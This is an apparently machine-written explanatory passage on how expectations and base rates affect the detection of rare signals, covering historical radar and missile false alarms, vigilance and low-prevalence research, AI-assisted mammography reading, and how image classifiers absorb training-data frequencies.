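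Tyler's low prior was defensible for someone in his position. He had seen the plotting board in use only once before, and the arrows on it that morning looked normal to him. On weekdays Lockard's screen was busy after seven with patrols, airliners and practice flights. Their superiors had reason to think an attack more likely. A joint Army and Navy estimate had named air attack as the main threat to Hawaii, and on 27 November Washington sent the Navy's commander a message introduced as a "war warning", according to the Army Pearl Harbor Board's *Critical Period*. The Army's version told General Walter Short, who commanded the troops in Hawaii, to pass the information to as few officers as possible. Short prepared for sabotage. Lockard had no instructions to watch for Japanese aircraft, and Bergquist did not know how tense relations with Japan had become.

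The Navy had separate evidence. At about 6:37 the destroyer *Ward* had fired on a small submarine near the harbour entrance, then reported the attack by radio. The duty officer at fleet headquarters asked for confirmation instead of sounding an alarm. A submarine at the harbour entrance and many aircraft to the north are nearly independent signs of an attack, so someone with both reports could have multiplied their likelihood ratios, but nobody had both.

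The lack of a working check did the most damage. Tyler also gave too little weight to the size of the echo, though a trained officer with a bomber liaison at the next desk would probably have corrected that in a minute. His prior matters least, because even a low prior probability of an attack would have justified a call. The National WWII Museum reports that every board he went before cleared him of negligence, but Time's *Pearl Harbor Report* quotes the Army board as writing that "the consequences of his action should be imposed upon him".

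There was time to check. Frank estimates that a battleship at sea needed eight to ten minutes to bring its crew to battle stations and close its watertight doors. Even if the ships had taken twice as long, a prompt alarm would have given their gunners time to get ready, although the Army's fighters and anti-aircraft batteries would probably still have been getting organised.

### Two nuclear alarms that officers doubted

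On 5 October 1960 a new American radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon and reported them as an apparent Soviet missile attack. The radar was the first station of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS). *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the warning's stated certainty as 99.9 percent.

According to *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, by the Air Force historian Ray, the station had reached its initial operating state only four days earlier. The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but the designers had apparently not considered that the beams could reach the moon and return. However the system calculated the 99.9 percent figure, it did not account for echoes from the moon, so the figure was only as reliable as the list of causes behind it. The missing cause produced a false alarm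 here, whereas a similar omission at Volvo led a system to miss a hazard.

The officers had evidence against the alarm as well as a low prior for an attack. A ballistic missile's landing point can be predicted, but the system had predicted none. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, the official history by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, reports that both the air defence command and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, treated the alarm as false. *BMEWS*, a recollection by someone who served at the site, adds that the angles, speeds and Doppler shifts (changes in frequency caused by motion) did not match a real threat. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was also in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made a Soviet attack on the United States seem less likely.

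It is unclear how calmly they reached that conclusion. Wright notes that some accounts describe a routine check and others something close to panic, and Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" with bombers waiting on runways. Workers did not finish Thule's tracking radar, which would help weed out false alarms, until the following July.

Delay could have been disastrous if the attack had been real. The planners expected a missile to take 33 to 46 minutes from the Soviet Union and the radar to give at least 15 minutes' warning. But the Air Force had an option between doing nothing and starting a war. Wainstein and colleagues explain that commanders could send bombers into the air on a doubtful warning and call them back, which they could not do with missiles. A false alarm does less harm when the response can be reversed, so the threshold for responding can be lower.

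On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more, all at its highest level of reliability. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would begin a nuclear war with five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. Investigators attributed the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

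The four extra launches were weak confirmation because they came from the same satellite system as the first, and a fault that can produce one false launch can easily produce five. Ground radar, a separate source, detected no missiles. This meant little at first, when real missiles would still have been below the horizon, but more with each minute that passed. The prior gave less reason to expect a false alarm than at Thule. Three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders were seriously worried about an American first strike.

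Petrov later described his confidence as about fifty-fifty. If that is right, his prior and the evidence together did not settle whether the attack was real, and the decision depended on the consequences of reporting it. A report would have given Soviet leaders a few more minutes to retaliate if the attack was real, but might have led them to start a war if it was not.

### The *Vincennes*, 3 July 1988

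The crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* expected an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airfield used by both airliners and military jets. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on its regular route to Dubai, running about half an hour late. Seven minutes after take-off, the *Vincennes* shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

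The crew of the *Vincennes* had reasons for their high prior on an attack. In May 1987 missiles from an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the *Stark*, which had not fired to defend itself. The crew also knew that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of a possible attack around the 4 July holiday. But military and civilian aircraft shared the airfield, and an airliner taking off from it was an ordinary event, so the crew should have given that explanation a substantial probability.

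The evidence for an attack was weak. One crew member reported an identification signal associated with Iranian military aircraft, and others began calling the contact an F-14. Several told the captain it was descending towards the ship and picking up speed, but the ship's recordings showed it climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, thought the military signal might have come from a different aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. They suggested that stress and an unconscious effort to fit the data to the expected attack had distorted the crew's reports, and called this "scenario fulfillment".

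Those reports were not independent, because the people making them had already heard "F-14". They would have sounded to the captain like several witnesses agreeing, but multiplying their likelihood ratios would have counted one mistake several times. The aircraft's failure to answer radio warnings was also poor evidence, because most of the warnings went out on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive.

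At Opana the expectation affected how Tyler interpreted an accurate report, while on the *Vincennes* it affected the reports themselves. If a crew reads an ambiguous altitude as a descent because it expects an attack, and then treats the descent as new evidence of an attack, it has used the prior twice. A stricter threshold gives only partial protection, because the false evidence can grow until it passes the threshold. To correct the error, someone has to check the raw readings. The captain of the *Sides*, a nearby American frigate that had the same aircraft on radar, judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

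The captain of the *Vincennes* had less than four minutes to decide, and a real attacker would have come closer to firing with each mile. He could not wait long, but rereading the altitude would have taken seconds.

### Judging the decisions apart from the results

| Case | Prior for an attack | Evidence for an attack | Independent check | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opana, 1941 | Low among the watchers, higher in their superiors' own estimates | Strong: an echo of 50 or more aircraft | Nobody called the bomber command or linked the *Ward*'s report | Low for a telephone call, with about 40 minutes left |
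| Thule, 1960 | Very low | A strong signal that did not behave like missiles | No tracking radar yet, though the data predicted no impact points | High, but commanders could recall bombers |
| Serpukhov-15, 1983 | Low, though raised by international tension | Five launches reported by one satellite system | Ground radar saw nothing | High, with only minutes left for retaliation |
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | High | Weak and partly misread | The *Sides* saw no threat | High if real, though rereading the display took seconds |

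Tyler and Petrov both discounted a machine's warning because it did not fit what they expected. The outcomes are a poor basis for judging their decisions, since Tyler would have been right on almost any other morning and Petrov could have been wrong. Tyler can be faulted for not calling the bomber command, which he had time to do and could have done easily. Petrov had a second source that disagreed with the first, and a false report from him could have been catastrophic.

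The Navy blamed the captain of the *Stark* for failing to defend his ship against a real attack. A little over a year later, the captain of the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner that he had mistaken for an attacking aircraft. An inquiry that looks only at the latest disaster will recommend moving the threshold for treating an aircraft as hostile in the direction that would have prevented it, which makes the opposite error more likely.

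Hindsight also makes weak evidence look strong. At about 6:45 on the morning of Pearl Harbor, American radar picked up two Japanese scout planes. Two unidentified aircraft were not unusual, and Frank doubts that even an alert center would have sounded an alarm. Treating every such pair as an attack would have caused constant false alarms. The record is also one-sided, because nobody holds an inquiry when an officer dismisses an odd echo that turns out to be a friendly bomber. These cases therefore cannot show how often expectation conflicts with the evidence and turns out to be right.

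### Long watches and rare signals

Lockard told the Army Pearl Harbor Board that it had been "a rather dull morning". He and Elliott had been on duty for three hours, and they noticed the echo because it was enormous. Fainter signals are easier to miss, and during the Second World War the Royal Air Force found that airborne radar operators on long patrols were missing submarine contacts. It asked Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, how long a watch should last.

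Mackworth built a test from a blank clock face with one pointer, which moved one step every second and occasionally jumped two steps at once. The watcher had to press a key after each double jump. Twelve double jumps occurred in every half-hour, or about one in 150 movements, at irregular intervals of up to ten minutes. In the main experiment, published in 1948, people sat alone at the clock for two hours. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and between 26 and 28 percent in each half-hour after that.

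Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. It differs from the low-prevalence effect because the double jumps were equally rare throughout, and only the time on watch changed. Mackworth found no decline in people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Telling watchers whether they had caught or missed each signal also largely prevented it.

Learning, as well as fatigue, may explain part of the decline in detections over a long watch. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory applied signal detection theory to long watches and found that false alarms fell along with hits, as they would if people were raising their threshold for reporting a signal. The following year Peter Colquhoun and Alan Baddeley varied how often signals appeared in practice before a watch. When signals were rare in the watch itself, people who had practised with frequent signals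 declined more than people who had practised with rare ones. The first group seems to have started with a prior that was too high and corrected it as the watch went on. If so, some of their extra misses resulted from a more accurate prior, and that may even be the right adjustment in an experiment where a miss does no harm.

Raja Parasuraman argued in *Science* in 1979 that the threshold shift could not always explain the decline. He found that discriminability, d′, fell during a watch when events arrived quickly and the watcher also had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. When events came slowly, or the watcher could see the standard and the event side by side, the threshold shift was enough to explain the decline. Mackworth's clock seems to belong with the tasks in which d′ falls, because it stepped every second and the watcher could compare each step only with the memory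 of earlier ones.

The two explanations are difficult to separate because false alarms are rare. Suppose a watcher at the clock starts with 16 percent misses and a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent, which is about nine false alarms in half an hour. Misses then rise to 27 percent. If only the threshold has moved, by about 0.4 standard deviations, false alarms should fall to about three. If only the hazard curve has moved, closer to the harmless one, there should still be about nine. The two predictions differ by about six key presses, and some of the presses recorded may be accidental.

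The calculation can mislead when the watcher is even more cautious. Someone who makes one false alarm in the first half-hour will probably make none in the last, and zero has no usable z-score, so experimenters substitute a small positive number. When hits keep falling after false alarms have reached zero, the calculated d′ drops even if only the threshold has moved. David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek made this objection in 2016 and argued that much of the evidence for falling discriminability in modern experiments might be an artefact of the calculation.

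The 2025 review *The vigilance decrement* warns that lapses of attention can mimic both a stricter threshold and a loss of discriminability, which complicates the dispute. Researchers can detect lapses by varying the strength of the signals, because a watcher with a stricter threshold will still catch very strong ones, while a watcher whose mind has wandered will miss some of them. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani did this with 99 young adults in 2021 and found a stricter threshold, lower discriminability (d′) and more frequent lapses by the end of the task. This suggests that Parasuraman was right that d′ falls in at least some watches, even if older experiments overstated the fall.

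The remedy for missed signals depends on their cause. If a watcher's threshold has drifted, supervisors can counter this by mixing in test signals and telling the watcher which ones were missed, much as an engineer would adjust the threshold of an automatic monitor. If the watcher has stopped looking, or can no longer tell a double jump from a single one, a more lenient threshold would mostly add false alarms, and a break would probably help more.

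## Radiologists and baggage screeners: why rare targets are missed

A radiologist can study a mammogram for as long as necessary, unlike a radar echo, which moves and fades. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested whether people still miss rare targets when they have unlimited time to look. Volunteers searched cluttered pictures that somewhat resembled X-rays of luggage. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that the volunteers missed 7 percent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Psychologists call this rise in the miss rate the low-prevalence effect.

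Targets are even rarer in real screening. About three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America are likely to have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. But radiologists have years of training and know the harm a missed cancer can do, so a result from volunteers might not have applied to them.

### The same 100 mammograms, read twice

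Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, ran an experiment inside a hospital's breast-screening service. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal work of 14 specialist radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent. The added images carried invented names and record numbers, and nobody reported recognising one as a test. One radiologist read each test case, and each radiologist read about eight of them. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

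The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic (15 of 50) and 12 percent in the laboratory. The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were detectable, since each was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers and seven were found by all six. False alarms rose from 20 percent of healthy cases in the clinic to 27 percent in the laboratory, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

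With only 50 cancers in the sample, the true miss rate in the clinic could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 44 percent. The measured rate is also a poor guide to how many cancers screening misses in general, because some of the cancers came from mammograms that an earlier radiologist had passed as normal. The groups of readers in the two phases also differed, but the six radiologists who took part in both showed the same pattern, with weaker statistical evidence.

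A harder problem is that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated with what they took for real patients, which would have reduced misses in the clinic. This is a good answer to the suspicion that they were careless there, but it does not address the consequences of false alarms. A false alarm in the clinic worries a woman and leads to more tests. Laboratory false alarms have no such consequences, which justifies a more lenient threshold even if cancer stays rare. A cleaner experiment was not possible, because radiologists would have noticed at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory version with realistic rarity would have required thousands of normal mammograms.

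By the standard formulas, the radiologists' threshold was about 0.44 standard deviations stricter in the clinic than in the laboratory. Their d′ was 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of this size. If the relative harm of misses and false alarms had stayed the same, raising the prevalence from 3 cancers in 1,000 to one in two should have moved the threshold by about 3.6 standard deviations, much more than it did. Judging by their actual thresholds, the radiologists acted in the clinic as if a missed cancer were roughly 270 times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, and in the laboratory as if it were less than twice as bad. The experiment is therefore good evidence that radiologists' thresholds depend on the setting, but much weaker evidence that the clinical threshold is too strict.

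Expertise does not seem to offer much protection. Across the experiments they pooled, Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professional searchers and novices in how far rarity moved the threshold.

### A stricter threshold and a shorter search

When targets are rare, people could require more evidence before reporting one, stop searching early, or both. They could also just be hurrying, because people who answer "no" a hundred times in a row tend to speed up.

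Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, tested the explanation that people hurry whichever answer they give most often. When 98 percent of simulated bags contained a target, people said "yes" no faster, contrary to that explanation. They made more false alarms, and they took much longer to say "no" on the rare occasions when they did. In a second experiment, the share of bags with a target rose and fell in a smooth wave over 1,000 trials. The threshold for calling an item a target and the time people took to say "no" followed the wave, while d′ and the time taken to say "yes" stayed level. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that prevalence changes both that threshold and the point at which people give up the search.

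Eye-tracking can show whether a particular miss was a failure of search, in which nobody looked at the target, or of judgement, in which somebody looked at it and dismissed it. Studies summarised in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) found that rarity increases both kinds of failure. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* reports an estimate that 24 to 36 percent of missed targets in mammography lie in areas the radiologist never searched. If so, most missed cancers are in areas the radiologist did search, and a longer search would not by itself have caught them.

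Experiments with road hazards can test the threshold while holding search time constant. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed drivers dashcam clips that each lasted a third of a second, so nobody could stop looking early. Some clips ended just before the driver filming had to brake or swerve. The 16 people in the first experiment missed 18 percent of hazards when half of the clips contained one and 40 percent when only 4 percent did. Their false alarms fell from 8.6 to 1.4 percent, and their sensitivity (d′) hardly changed. A stricter threshold is therefore enough to produce the effect, although in an unhurried search the decision to stop looking probably adds to it.

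Dewis and colleagues suggest instead that people miss rare targets because long runs of empty displays bore them and their minds wander. They had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10 or 50 percent of displays, and after a quarter of the trials asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. That would greatly change how psychologists understand the effect, and it fits the evidence from long watches that lapses of attention can mimic a stricter threshold. But the experimenters controlled only how often targets appeared, and relied on people's own reports of when their minds had wandered. Mind wandering also made people slower to say "no", whereas rare targets make people faster, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Nor does it easily explain why, in later experiments,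 telling people whether each answer was right could make them miss more targets.

### Expecting a target here, now, or of this kind

People learn more than how often targets appear overall. Becker and colleagues (2024) note that searchers learn which locations and features are likely to go with a target, and use repeated layouts to guide where they look, often without being aware of it. The wave experiment shows that they also learn when targets are likely. Such cues make a search more efficient on average by drawing attention away from the places and times where targets are unlikely. In a driving-simulator study by Vanessa Beanland and colleagues, described by Kosovicheva and colleagues, people had to report every bus and motorcycle. Those who met many buses and few motorcycles were slower to notice a motorcycle, and the reverse was true when motorcycles were common.

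Instructions can also shape what people expect, but experience seems to have more influence. Kosovicheva and colleagues warned some of their drivers that people often miss rare events and asked them to look out for the rare hazards. The warning made no reliable difference. With or without it, people missed about 37 percent when hazards appeared in 10 percent of clips, and 57 percent when they appeared in 1 percent. The 57 percent figure is rough because each person saw only five hazards at that rate.

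Laboratories rarely test targets that appear less than once in 100 trials, because volunteers would have to sit through thousands of empty displays. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, avoided this problem by using data from *Airport Scanner*, a smartphone game in which players look for banned items in simulated X-rays of luggage. Across millions of bags, detection fell roughly with the logarithm of an item's frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared in more than 1 percent of bags, but only 27 percent of those in fewer than 0.15 percent, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

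These figures concern the rarity of each kind of item, and players could be finding plenty of other contraband in the meantime. That makes the figures more relevant to screening. Mitroff and Biggs point out that architectural distortion, a warping of breast tissue that can indicate cancer, appears in fewer than 0.05 percent of mammograms, about a tenth as often as cancer. But measuring rarity by item also makes it less clear why players miss rare items. A player who has seen an item only once or twice may not know what it looks like, which is a problem of discriminability. The game's designers may also have made some rare items harder to see.

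### Three findings that seemed to disagree

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of the misses were keypress errors. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and food, and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous answer. Without the key, people missed 10 percent of tools when half of the displays contained one, and 31 percent when only 2 percent of displays did. The group with the key had similar miss rates before corrections. After corrections, its rates fell to 4 and 10 percent, and the difference between those two rates was not statistically reliable. Almost all of the corrections turned a miss into a hit, so people had evidently seen the tool a moment after pressing "no".

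This explanation is convincing for fast, repetitive searches, in which people answered in under three seconds on average, but not for every search. When Kosovicheva and colleagues let drivers correct their answers, the drivers still missed 34 percent of rare hazards, compared with 18 percent of common ones. Misses also stayed fairly high when Wolfe's group penalised people for answering too fast. The cancers that radiologists missed in the hospital are even less likely to have been slips. Fleck and Mitroff thought their explanation would not cover radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image, so they doubted that rarity caused radiologists' misses at all.

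They had some support from David Gur, whose team had tested radiologists in a laboratory and reported in 2003 that prevalence had no significant effect on accuracy. But the team measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on where the threshold lies. A reader could become much stricter about what to report as cancer, and miss many more cancers, without changing that area. This choice of measure mostly explains the apparent contradiction. Evans and colleagues report that when Gur's team reanalysed the data in 2008, the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence as they would if the threshold had moved.

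In 2018, David Levari and colleagues found the opposite effect: rarity lowered the threshold for identifying a target. They showed people dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. As examples of a category become scarce, people expand the category to include things they would previously have left out, which Levari's group named "prevalence-induced concept change."

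Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference to whether people learn if their answers are right. They repeated the dot task, abruptly cutting the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 percent. People who were told after each dot whether they had been correct became stricter about calling a dot blue, while those who were not told became more lenient. The proposed explanation is that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "yes" less often, wonder whether they are overlooking something and compensate, whereas people with feedback see that most of their errors are now false alarms and cut down on those. People who did the task with feedback first stayed stricter after the feedback stopped.

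The evidence from searches is similar, except that without feedback the threshold tends to stay the same rather than become clearly more lenient. Kosovicheva and colleagues found almost no low-prevalence effect when they withheld feedback; people missed 27 percent of rare hazards and 24 percent of common ones. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had two groups of about 100 people search for a T among Ls, and gave only one group feedback. That group missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, while the other group's misses did not reliably change and its false alarms rose. Across the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the threshold shifted considerably more when people got feedback after every trial, and they warn that laboratory studies using such feedback may exaggerate the effect in real workplaces.

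People can miss rare targets even without feedback, since Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers received none and still missed 31 percent of rare tools. They had been told beforehand how often to expect a tool, so knowing that targets are rare may matter more than how people find out. Radiologists know that cancers are rare, and their feedback is also likely to be lopsided. Further tests will usually show within weeks that a recalled woman is healthy, while a missed cancer may take a year or more to be discovered, and the radiologist who missed it may never hear about it. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that drivers get similarly lopsided feedback, since they keep finding out that they did not need to brake.

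### Remedies

Most attempts to reduce the effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven that Wolfe's group tried, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only one increased the detection of rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers used an eye tracker to show people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at, but this did not make them search more thoroughly. Filming people as they searched improved their detection overall but left the gap between rare and common targets unchanged. Results conflict on whether having two people read every image helps, and a second reader is expensive.

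The remedy that worked for Wolfe's group was a burst of trials in which half of the displays contained a target and people got feedback after each response. When people then returned to rare targets without feedback, they found more of them than before. They also made more false alarms, so at least part of the improvement came from a more lenient threshold for reporting a target.

Becker and colleagues compared such a burst with 50 extra targets scattered through the session. When 102 students searched for a T among Ls, both methods raised the hit rate by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed at about 2 percent or less. The students also took longer to decide that a display had no target, about 3.0 seconds on average instead of 2.8. Better detection with no more false alarms would be an improvement in d′.

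In a second experiment, people searched for either a T or an O, and the extra targets mainly helped them find whichever letter appeared more often among those extras. Eye-tracking in a third experiment suggested that this happened because the extra targets drew people's eyes towards items with similar features, without making them inspect more items or relax their threshold for calling something a target. A fourth experiment indicated that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone did not produce it. Many countries already require a system that projects fictitious weapons into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, mainly to train screeners and measure their performance. If the results of the letter experiments carry over, those images would help screeners find weapons that resemble the projected ones but would do little to help them find a new kind of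 bomb. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not produce a higher hit rate than having two people read each mammogram.

Researchers can also falsely tell searchers that they have missed some targets, which makes them more willing to report a target and helps them find more of the real ones. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammogram-reading task in which exaggerated reports of misses made people too willing to report a target, reversing the usual effect of rarity. Such feedback works by giving people a false prior. That might be justified if the true prior had made them more cautious than the harms of misses and false alarms warrant, but it is deception, and a professional who found out would have reason to distrust all later feedback. Paying people more for finding the rare target is more honest. *Graded prioritisation of targets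 in search* reports that unequal rewards did help people find rare targets, though prevalence had a stronger influence than reward when the two conflicted.

*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, with about 40 adults each, on "similarity search", which replaces the question "is there a target?" with "which item looks most like a target?" People given the usual question showed a strong low-prevalence effect, but the experimenters could not detect one with similarity search. When a target was present, people using similarity search frequently picked it.

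Every suitcase contains an item that looks more like a gun than the others do, so a screener who picks it out must still decide whether it is one. Becker and colleagues describe a follow-up in which people picked the most similar item and then said whether it was a target. The low-prevalence effect came back at the second step. This would be expected if rarity mainly affects the threshold for calling something a target, since picking the most similar item requires no threshold. Similarity search might still be useful if the second step added new evidence, such as a scan from a different angle, rather than having the same person judge the same picture again.

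### Reading with an AI's opinion on the screen

Mammography software marks suspicious areas, which gives the radiologist a new expectation about each image. A pilot study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, tested what happens when that expectation is wrong. Ten readers assessed mammograms on their own and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. The final test set had 60 cases. For 14 cancers that the AI had wrongly cleared, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

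Eye tracking showed that readers made 0.44 fixations per second on those cancer cases with the AI and 0.47 without it, and that their fixations were about 4 percent shorter with the AI. These changes are small compared with the drop in the hit rate, which nearly halved. They cannot show whether a reader looked at the cancer itself, but they suggest that the AI's failure to flag the cancer affected readers' conclusions more than their search.

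The AI had cleared 20 of the 60 test cases, and 14 of those 20 were cancers, whereas in real screening almost every woman whom a decent AI clears is healthy. Suppose an AI catches 80 percent of cancers and clears 90 percent of healthy women. Its all-clear is then 4.5 times as likely for a healthy woman as for a woman with cancer, and a reader with a d′ of 2 should raise the threshold by about 0.75 standard deviations. A fall from 71 to 39 percent corresponds to a rise of about 0.83. The readers may therefore have trusted the AI roughly as much as would be justified for such a system in ordinary use. This assumes that the AI and the reader make independent mistakes. If both tend to miss the same faint cancers, an all-clear gives the reader less new information and should move the threshold less.

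Readers were also less likely to recall healthy women when using the AI, even when it had wrongly marked something. They correctly passed 39 percent of those cases with the AI, up from 21 percent without it. On one normal mammogram, the AI displayed three marks with suspicion scores of 10 and 35 percent. Six of the ten readers had marked something on it when working alone, but two did with the AI. The low scores beside the marks may have reassured them.

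A larger experiment shows how an AI's threshold can shift a radiologist's threshold towards it. Three breast radiologists in Sweden read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom received a cancer diagnosis within two years. In the original screening at Karolinska University Hospital, where cancer was rare, radiologists had caught 61 percent of these cancers and recalled 2 percent of the healthy women. Reading the mammograms without AI, the three caught 81 percent of the cancers and recalled 33 percent of the healthy women. Nobody had told them how many cancers to expect, but they seem to have noticed that cancer was common in this group. The results may also differ because the original radiologists were different people and could see each woman's biopsy history and any reported symptoms.

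Six weeks later the three radiologists read the same list with an AI. The experimenters had set the AI's threshold to match the false-alarm rate of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, which made it far stricter than the three radiologists' own. The radiologists' hit rate fell from 81 to 75 percent, and their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly passed, rose from 67 to 86 percent. By the standard formulas, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.75, so they had become better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but they found fewer cancers because their threshold became about 0.4 standard deviations stricter. They missed 39 cancers they had caught without the AI and caught 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23, and they recalled 71 fewer healthy women. On that list, the change is an improvement only if a missed cancer is less than about three times as bad as a needless recall,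 and few patients would accept that valuation. In ordinary screening, healthy women outnumber women with cancer by hundreds to one, so a similar change in the two rates would look much better, but radiologists there would also start from a stricter threshold.

Nearly all the readings that the radiologists changed after seeing the AI's result went from suspicious to clear. One radiologist changed 66 in that direction and 2 in the other, and another changed 102 and 4. Of the borderline cases they cleared this way, 30 to 39 percent were cancers. The radiologists gave up a correct suspicion more readily when the signs were subtle, as with architectural distortion, than when they were distinct, as with the small calcium deposits called microcalcifications. An AI can therefore easily lead readers to abandon a correct answer about a sign they already tend to miss because it is so rare.

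Hospitals can also use AI to sort mammograms into high-risk and low-risk lists before anyone reads them. A radiologist reading the low-risk list reasonably expects very few cancers, and will probably become stricter about what looks suspicious. A cancer that the AI put on that list by mistake must then look worse than usual to be noticed, so the AI's error makes the radiologist's error more likely. One research team has tried keeping the AI in the background, where it interrupts only when the radiologist seems about to make an obvious mistake. This keeps the AI from influencing the radiologist's first reading, but it doesn't help when the AI has also missed the cancer.

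## How training builds a prior into a model

A radiologist learns from years of practice how common cancer is. An image classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort images into categories, also learns from those examples how common each category is, although nobody enters a base rate into it.

### How the frequencies get into the score

Suppose a factory trains a classifier on a million images of engine parts, 100 of which show a crack. For each image, the classifier outputs a score, s, between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to minimize the average penalty. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is −ln(s) for a cracked part and −ln(1 − s) for a sound one, so a confident mistake incurs a much larger penalty than a hesitant one.

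Now take one appearance, a faint line near a bolt hole. It occurs on 50 of the cracked parts and on 1 percent of the sound ones, which is 9,999 images. If nothing else distinguishes these images, the classifier has to give them all the same score, and their total penalty is

−50 ln(s) − 9,999 ln(1 − s)

This is smallest when s = 50/(50 + 9,999), or about 0.5 percent. The best score is therefore the share of cracked parts among the training images that show this line. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, because the line is 50 times as likely on a cracked part as on a sound one and the prior odds of a crack are 1 to 9,999. The score combines the evidence from the line with the base rate of cracks in the training data.

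Other penalties have much the same effect. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Any Reasonable Cost Function Can Be Used for a Posteriori Probability Approximation*, showed that with two categories, training with any "reasonable" cost function can produce outputs that a formula converts into these probabilities. Real networks only approximate them, and the approximation is likely to be worst for rare categories. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) points out that on very uneven data, a classifier that always gives the most common answer is highly accurate. In the factory, such a classifier would be right 99.99 percent of the time without using the image.

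### How a place becomes part of the prior

A classifier receives the whole image, so the background affects its score. Suppose that pedestrians appear in 1 in 20 training images of city streets and 1 in 100,000 images of motorways, and that a blurry upright shape is 200 times as likely to appear in an image with a pedestrian as in one without. A classifier that has learned these frequencies gives the shape a pedestrian score of 91 percent on a street and 0.2 percent on a motorway.

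Both scores are correct while the frequencies hold, but a crash changes the frequencies because people get out of their cars. If 1 in 100 images near a crash contains a pedestrian, the same shape should score 67 percent, but a classifier that has not learned that pedestrians are more common near crashes will still give it 0.2 percent. Correcting for the overall frequency of pedestrians would not solve this, because it multiplies the odds in every place by the same factor. Engineers would need a separate base rate for crash scenes, and they may have no data to estimate it.

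If the training data contain no pedestrians on motorways, the penalty keeps falling as the pedestrian score for every motorway image approaches zero. The classifier may still recognise a person there from what it learned on streets, but training never rewarded it for doing so. One remedy is to break the link between object and place. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) does this with "context-shift augmentation", which puts objects from rare categories on backgrounds taken from images of common ones.

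### A strict threshold or missing features

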